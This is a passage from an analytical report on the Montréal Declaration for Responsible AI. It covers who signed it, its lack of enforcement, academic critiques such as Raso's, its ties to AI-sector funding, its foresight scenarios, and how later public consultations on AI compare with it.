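- *The table records.* These would include anonymised notes, posters and transcripts from all 45 tables, so that readers could look for proposals that the findings leave out.
- *The coding.* Readers would need the definition of each category and the passages placed in it, ideally with a second researcher's independent attempt at sorting the same material.
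- *The drafts.* Dated versions with reasons for each change would show when solidarity appeared and why knowledge lost its own principle.
- *A source for each clause.* A list could link each of the 62 clauses to a table, a questionnaire answer, a brief or a drafter's own suggestion, and give reasons for rejecting the main proposals that did not make it.
- *The participants' verdict.* The organisers could have sent the near-final text back to the tables and published the replies, including those from people who did not recognise what they had said.

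## What the Declaration changed and what critics say of its reach

Signing the Declaration creates no legal duty. On the project's signing page, *I sign the Declaration*, people can sign as citizens or for an organisation. The page lists no tasks for signatories, no checks on their conduct and no penalty for ignoring the principles. A signature is a public statement of support, and it has force only if customers, employees or journalists hold the signatory to it.

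*The Montréal Declaration* (2021), an English edition of the text, addresses a wide readership: people who want to develop AI or write rules for it, people who want to contest "bad or unwise approaches", and politicians.

*The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, an undated page on the project's website, lists 306 organisations. An earlier copy, also undated, lists 277 and apparently counts one company twice, as "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI". The signatories include Québec's privacy commission, the National Research Council of Canada and many small firms, and the website highlights the City of Montréal and Québec's financial regulator. The Munich "embassy" of Užupis, a self-declared artists' republic in Vilnius, has also signed. The signing page gives no total for individuals.

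### Direct influence and mere resemblance

In testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee, available on openparliament.ca, Dilhac explained how the non-binding Montréal Declaration was supposed to take effect. He compared it with the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of principles for medical research on people that is also non-binding. He said the team was working to turn the Montréal principles into industrial standards and into human rights for a digital society, and hoped to consult people across Canada about those rights. The Montréal Declaration also came with 35 public policy recommendations.

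Research ethics committees can refuse to approve a study that departs from the Helsinki principles, and medical journals can refuse to publish it. The Montréal Declaration's weakness was that no comparable bodies could enforce it, so it depended on other institutions choosing to build it into their own rules.

Obvia, a Québec-based research network on the social effects of AI, built a tool from the Declaration. *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) turns the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design, run or manage AI systems. An unnamed organisation commissioned the tool. The English translation dates from October 2025.

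For each question, a team chooses an answer on a scale from "a lot" to "no", then writes down what would improve the result. One question is whether users can change or delete their personal data at any time without the team's help. On this point the guide is closer than the Declaration to what workshop participants wanted. But it has no pass mark or outside reviewer, and its 41 questions don't cover whether the team should build the system at all. Marchildon and colleagues don't report how many teams have used the guide.

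The Office of Québec's Chief Scientist has also promoted and relied on the Declaration, according to Raso's McGill Law Journal article *Responsible AI* (2024). The Declaration has therefore directly influenced the office, but the office is an ally, since the Chief Scientist heads the research funder that unveiled the Declaration with the university.

The project counts its effects broadly. Montréal Declaration (2022) describes an activity report covering initiatives that were "on the basis of or inspired by" the principles, which are quite different degrees of influence. Some later projects were small. The Montréal Declaration website presents a project on access to AI for people with disabilities, which received $13,276 in funding, as a way of implementing the Declaration. It also announces a play about responsible AI.

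Evidence of influence on law is weaker. In December 2025 Québec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique issued *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle*, a set of twelve principles that the province's public bodies must apply when they use AI. The principles cover equity, responsibility, sustainability and explainability, which are all in the Declaration. But these themes are common in AI ethics, and the ministry cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for its definition of AI but does not mention the Declaration.

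A principle of solidarity would be a better sign of borrowing, because Dilhac told the committee that other documents did not have one. The ministry's list includes neither solidarity nor democratic participation. It does have a separate principle of security, which the eight citizens who discussed self-driving cars had wanted but the Declaration's drafters had not included. The two lists are therefore similar, but there is no sign that the Declaration directly influenced the ministry's. Raso also discusses Canada's federal directive on automated decisions and its proposed AI law, but does not trace either to the Declaration.

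### What signatories did with the principle of responsibility

Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics, spent the autumn of 2023 at Mila studying the Declaration's impact on organisations that had signed it. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023), he contacted nearly 150 of them and obtained about ten interviews. The respondents included investment funds, software companies, artists, human rights bodies and centres that help people in difficulty.

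Their accounts of responsibility had little in common:

- One software company accepted responsibility for the results of its product, which could end up in medical robots or self-driving cars, but thought its own share was small.
- An organisation in the social economy relied on collective decisions, with one vote per person regardless of capital.
- At another organisation, the engineers left responsibility to an ethicist, who supervised the project from design to launch.
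- One respondent said that people should teach the young a sense of responsibility and the golden rule.

Bretel found that signatories often treated responsibility as a synonym for ethics. Many had little to do with computing and had signed what they took to be a general code of ethics. Some came to the Declaration after harassment, bereavement, plagiarism or identity theft. Bretel concluded that AI organisations were interested in responsibility but still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced.

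These interviews show what some signatories believe, but they are poor evidence of the Declaration's effect on practice. None of the reported answers describes a product or decision that an organisation changed because it had signed. The closest example is the ethicist who followed a project to launch, but Bretel does not say whether the organisation hired the ethicist before or after signing. Only about 7% of the organisations gave an interview, and those that did were probably among the more committed. Dilhac was one of Bretel's three supervisors, and the report appeared on the Declaration's website. The modest findings are more credible because of these ties, since the project had no obvious reason to understate its influence.

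### A voluntary text and a choice of texts

Direct criticism of the Declaration is scarce. Raso searched for every published article about it and found five from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none by legal scholars.

Raso's simplest objection is that initiatives like the Declaration make broad commitments without "teeth". Nobody can lose a licence for breaching the Declaration. Engineers and lawyers also work under vague ethical principles, but their professions have licences, complaints procedures and officials who can impose penalties.

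Dilhac would reply that the text was meant to guide laws and standards, not replace them. That is a fair account of its purpose, but seven years after publication there is little evidence that it has guided any law.

The professions may offer a better route. The French list of signatories, Déclaration de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, includes Québec's professional orders for physiotherapists and human resources advisers. These orders could write parts of the Declaration into rules they already enforce. Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* reports that the researchers Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis published a model code of ethics on AI for health professionals in January 2023, though a model code has no force until an order adopts it.

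A related worry is that each new ethics statement gives companies another text to choose from, so they can pick the least demanding. Raso lists Microsoft, Google, the consultancy McKinsey and Toronto's Vector Institute among the organisations with their own principles, but gives no example of a company choosing the Declaration because it was easy. The Declaration's clauses on lethal decisions and on capturing people's attention make it in some ways a bad choice for a company that wants an easy text. But when nobody checks compliance, a company can sign a demanding text as easily as a lenient one.

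Principles may have little effect even at companies that sincerely adopt them. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, cite earlier research showing that awareness of responsible AI principles alone did not change what practitioners did. Many practitioners found such guidance too abstract to apply to their own projects. Obvia's questionnaire is an attempt to address this problem.

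### Raso's two binaries

Raso's deeper objection is that the Declaration would regulate badly even if it were binding and carried penalties, because it depends on two misleading distinctions.

The first is between artificial and natural intelligence. The preamble presents AI systems as performing tasks, such as processing large amounts of information, that people once thought only natural intelligence could do. Raso replies that such work has always taken many people, along with records, tools and institutions, and that the same is true of AI. When a government agency refuses someone a benefit, the refusal may come from a combination of old data, a software setting, an official's habits and the agency's rules.

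The Declaration requires public authorities to make the code of their decision algorithms accessible, unless misuse would be dangerous. It also requires a justification that gives the main factors behind a decision. A claimant could receive both and still not learn that the problem was a faulty database or a caseworker with no time to correct it. Raso would give specific duties to the people who build databases, train front-line staff and audit systems. That is a useful improvement, though Raso concedes that the Declaration already treats AI partly as a system with many actors, for instance by providing for people to deliberate on the objectives and limits of AI that affects them.

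The second distinction is between future harms and past and present ones. Raso points out that the Declaration's title refers to the "development" of AI, as if its use were still to come. Raso adds that the consultations seem to have dealt with hypothetical cases when they could have examined existing tools for border control, facial recognition and risk assessment. Treating harm as a future problem makes it easier to avoid asking which existing tools governments should ban.

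There is good evidence for part of Raso's criticism. *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (Senneville-Robert, 2021) cites books from 2016 and 2017 on how predictive models in courts, policing and subsidised housing reproduced discrimination or made it worse. The organisers nevertheless set their story about a woman's risk of reoffending in the future, in 2025. But Raso is wrong to suggest that the workshops ignored risk assessment, since participants discussed both that story and predictive policing.

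Some of Raso's other claims are also too strong. The consultations lasted about one year, not two, and the organisers published the names of about 220 participants, although Raso writes that no such information is easily available. Raso argues that the commitment to "all sentient beings" could justify neglecting people classed as non-sentient, and connects it with eugenics, but the phrase more naturally extends concern to animals. Raso also suggests that the equity principle leaves racial and gender hierarchies acceptable, but the same principle forbids AI systems from reproducing discrimination based on ethnic or sexual differences. A stronger criticism is that the Declaration allows AI to cause "ill-being" if it brings a greater well-being, without saying who decides this.

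Raso's fieldwork included attending events in Montréal and Toronto and interviewing technologists and ethicists. The field notes cited in the article date from June 2023, nearly five years after the 2018 workshops. They support Raso's finding that AI developers often resist knowledge that challenges their vision of the future, sometimes with hostility, but they are weaker evidence about what happened at the workshops. Raso proposes opening the drafting to dissent and bringing in scholars of race, disability, media and technology, fields that Raso found missing from the Declaration's team.

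### Ties to the AI sector and its money

In *How to translate artificial intelligence?* (2020), the sociologists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin argue that the Declaration helped to make AI acceptable. According to Raso's summary, they say the drafters defined in advance the problems they meant to solve and gave everyone else a limited role in solving them. They also say the drafters mentioned dangers mainly to show awareness, and so turned criticism into a justification for carrying on. The organisers did print hostile questions from the public in their introduction, but they may have done so either because they were open to criticism or because printing it helped to neutralise it.

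Senneville-Robert's thesis also discusses the Declaration under the heading of legitimising AI research, in a chapter that pairs it with Quayside, a planned smart district in Toronto. These critics are not independent of one another, since Roberge supervised the thesis, Senneville-Robert co-wrote the 2020 article, and Raso relies on that article.

The financial ties are easier to document. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, put the public funding announced for Mila since 2017 at $144 million. In 2018, when the Université de Montréal was running the Declaration's workshops, a committee co-chaired by its rector, Guy Breton, recommended that Québec give Mila $80 million over five years. Nine of the 20 Mila researchers who received federally funded AI chairs in 2018–2019 also had an industrial affiliation. They included two of the Declaration's drafters, Bengio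 at Element AI and Pineau at Facebook.

None of this proves that the university created the Declaration to attract money, and governments had announced much of the funding before the final text came out. But the university had an interest in continued AI research, and a text on how to develop AI responsibly served that interest better than one that questioned the spending.

The same figures support a criticism about power. The organisers had wanted citizens to discuss the general direction of AI research, but Colleret and Gingras argue that the few researchers and entrepreneurs who advised governments on AI also benefited from the resulting investment. Workshop participants had no vote on that money. The budgets belonged to governments, so the organisers could not have given them one, but they could have asked the funders to reserve a decision for participants, such as the priorities of one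 research programme.

### The scenarios and the real 2025

A story could start a useful discussion even if it was a poor forecast, but three of the organisers' examples show which changes the exercise prepared people for.

The self-driving car scenario was right about the vehicles, as driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025. But Montréal did not yet have the district the scenario described, where a central system ran the traffic between safety barriers. The participants' questions about hacking, surveillance and who gets the better routes also apply to private taxi fleets.

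The story about the risk score in court described tools that were already in use when the participants met, so they discussed a present problem as if it were a future one. This supports Raso's second objection.

With Melody, the medical chatbot, the organisers correctly foresaw that frightened people would describe their symptoms to a machine. But Melody does only one job, as do the risk score and the smart refrigerator. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the same chatbot could soon discuss symptoms, draft a pupil's essay and write computer code. The scenarios were sorted into health, education, justice, work and the smart city, which made them badly suited to a product relevant to all five.

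By the autumn of 2023, signatories were telling Bretel about generative AI that invented facts or leaked confidential information. Bretel thought the Declaration's concepts could be adapted to such systems, perhaps with some changes to the recommendations. That is probably right, but principles as broad as prudence and responsibility could be applied to almost anything.

The participants' demand that a human make the final decision is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with some independence. The demand suits a judge or doctor who receives a recommendation, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so it is less clear which decision is the final one. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique requires public bodies to have ways for people to approve, interrupt or stop an agent's actions, and suggests approval before critical steps,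 an emergency stop and real-time monitoring. These rules keep the participants' demand and add mechanisms that the Declaration lacks.

### Public input in later consultations

Later government consultations on AI suggest that weak links between public input and decisions are not unique to Montréal. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three of them. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Colombia 73 on a plan for adopting AI ethically. More than half of Colombia's respondents were academics. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what they heard.

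Montréal compares well on turnout, with 500 participants, or about six for every 100,000 people in Québec, against roughly two submissions per 100,000 people in Australia. Its participants also spent hours in discussion. Most people who answered the governments' calls only sent in comments, though Australia also held a virtual town hall and several roundtables.

Aaronson and Moreno judge consultations on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. "Co-construction" sounds like the second-highest level, collaboration, at which organisers promise to use people's advice as far as possible. At the middle level, involvement, organisers promise to explain how public input influenced the decision. The Montréal organisers published detailed findings from the workshops but did not explain the source of each clause, so they only partly met even the standard for involvement.

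The three governments could change policy but made little visible use of what people told them. The Montréal workshops clearly influenced the Declaration's text, but the people who wrote it could not make anyone follow it.

Companies have a similar problem. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them and compared their practice with 56 guidance documents from public and non-profit bodies. Those documents recommend involving outsiders partly to shift power towards the people AI affects, but the companies consulted people mostly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules.

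The Canadian federal government's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, which it called a "national sprint", met organised opposition. In *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'Innovation numérique* (2025), civil society groups and individuals accused the government of seriously disregarding well-known public concerns about AI. They wanted a more representative task force and a rewritten, more impartial survey. The letter gives only the opponents' view, so it is not enough to show whether the consultation was unfair. Outsiders will find that hard to judge because, according to Aaronson and Moreno, Canada withholds some of the comments it receives for privacy reasons.
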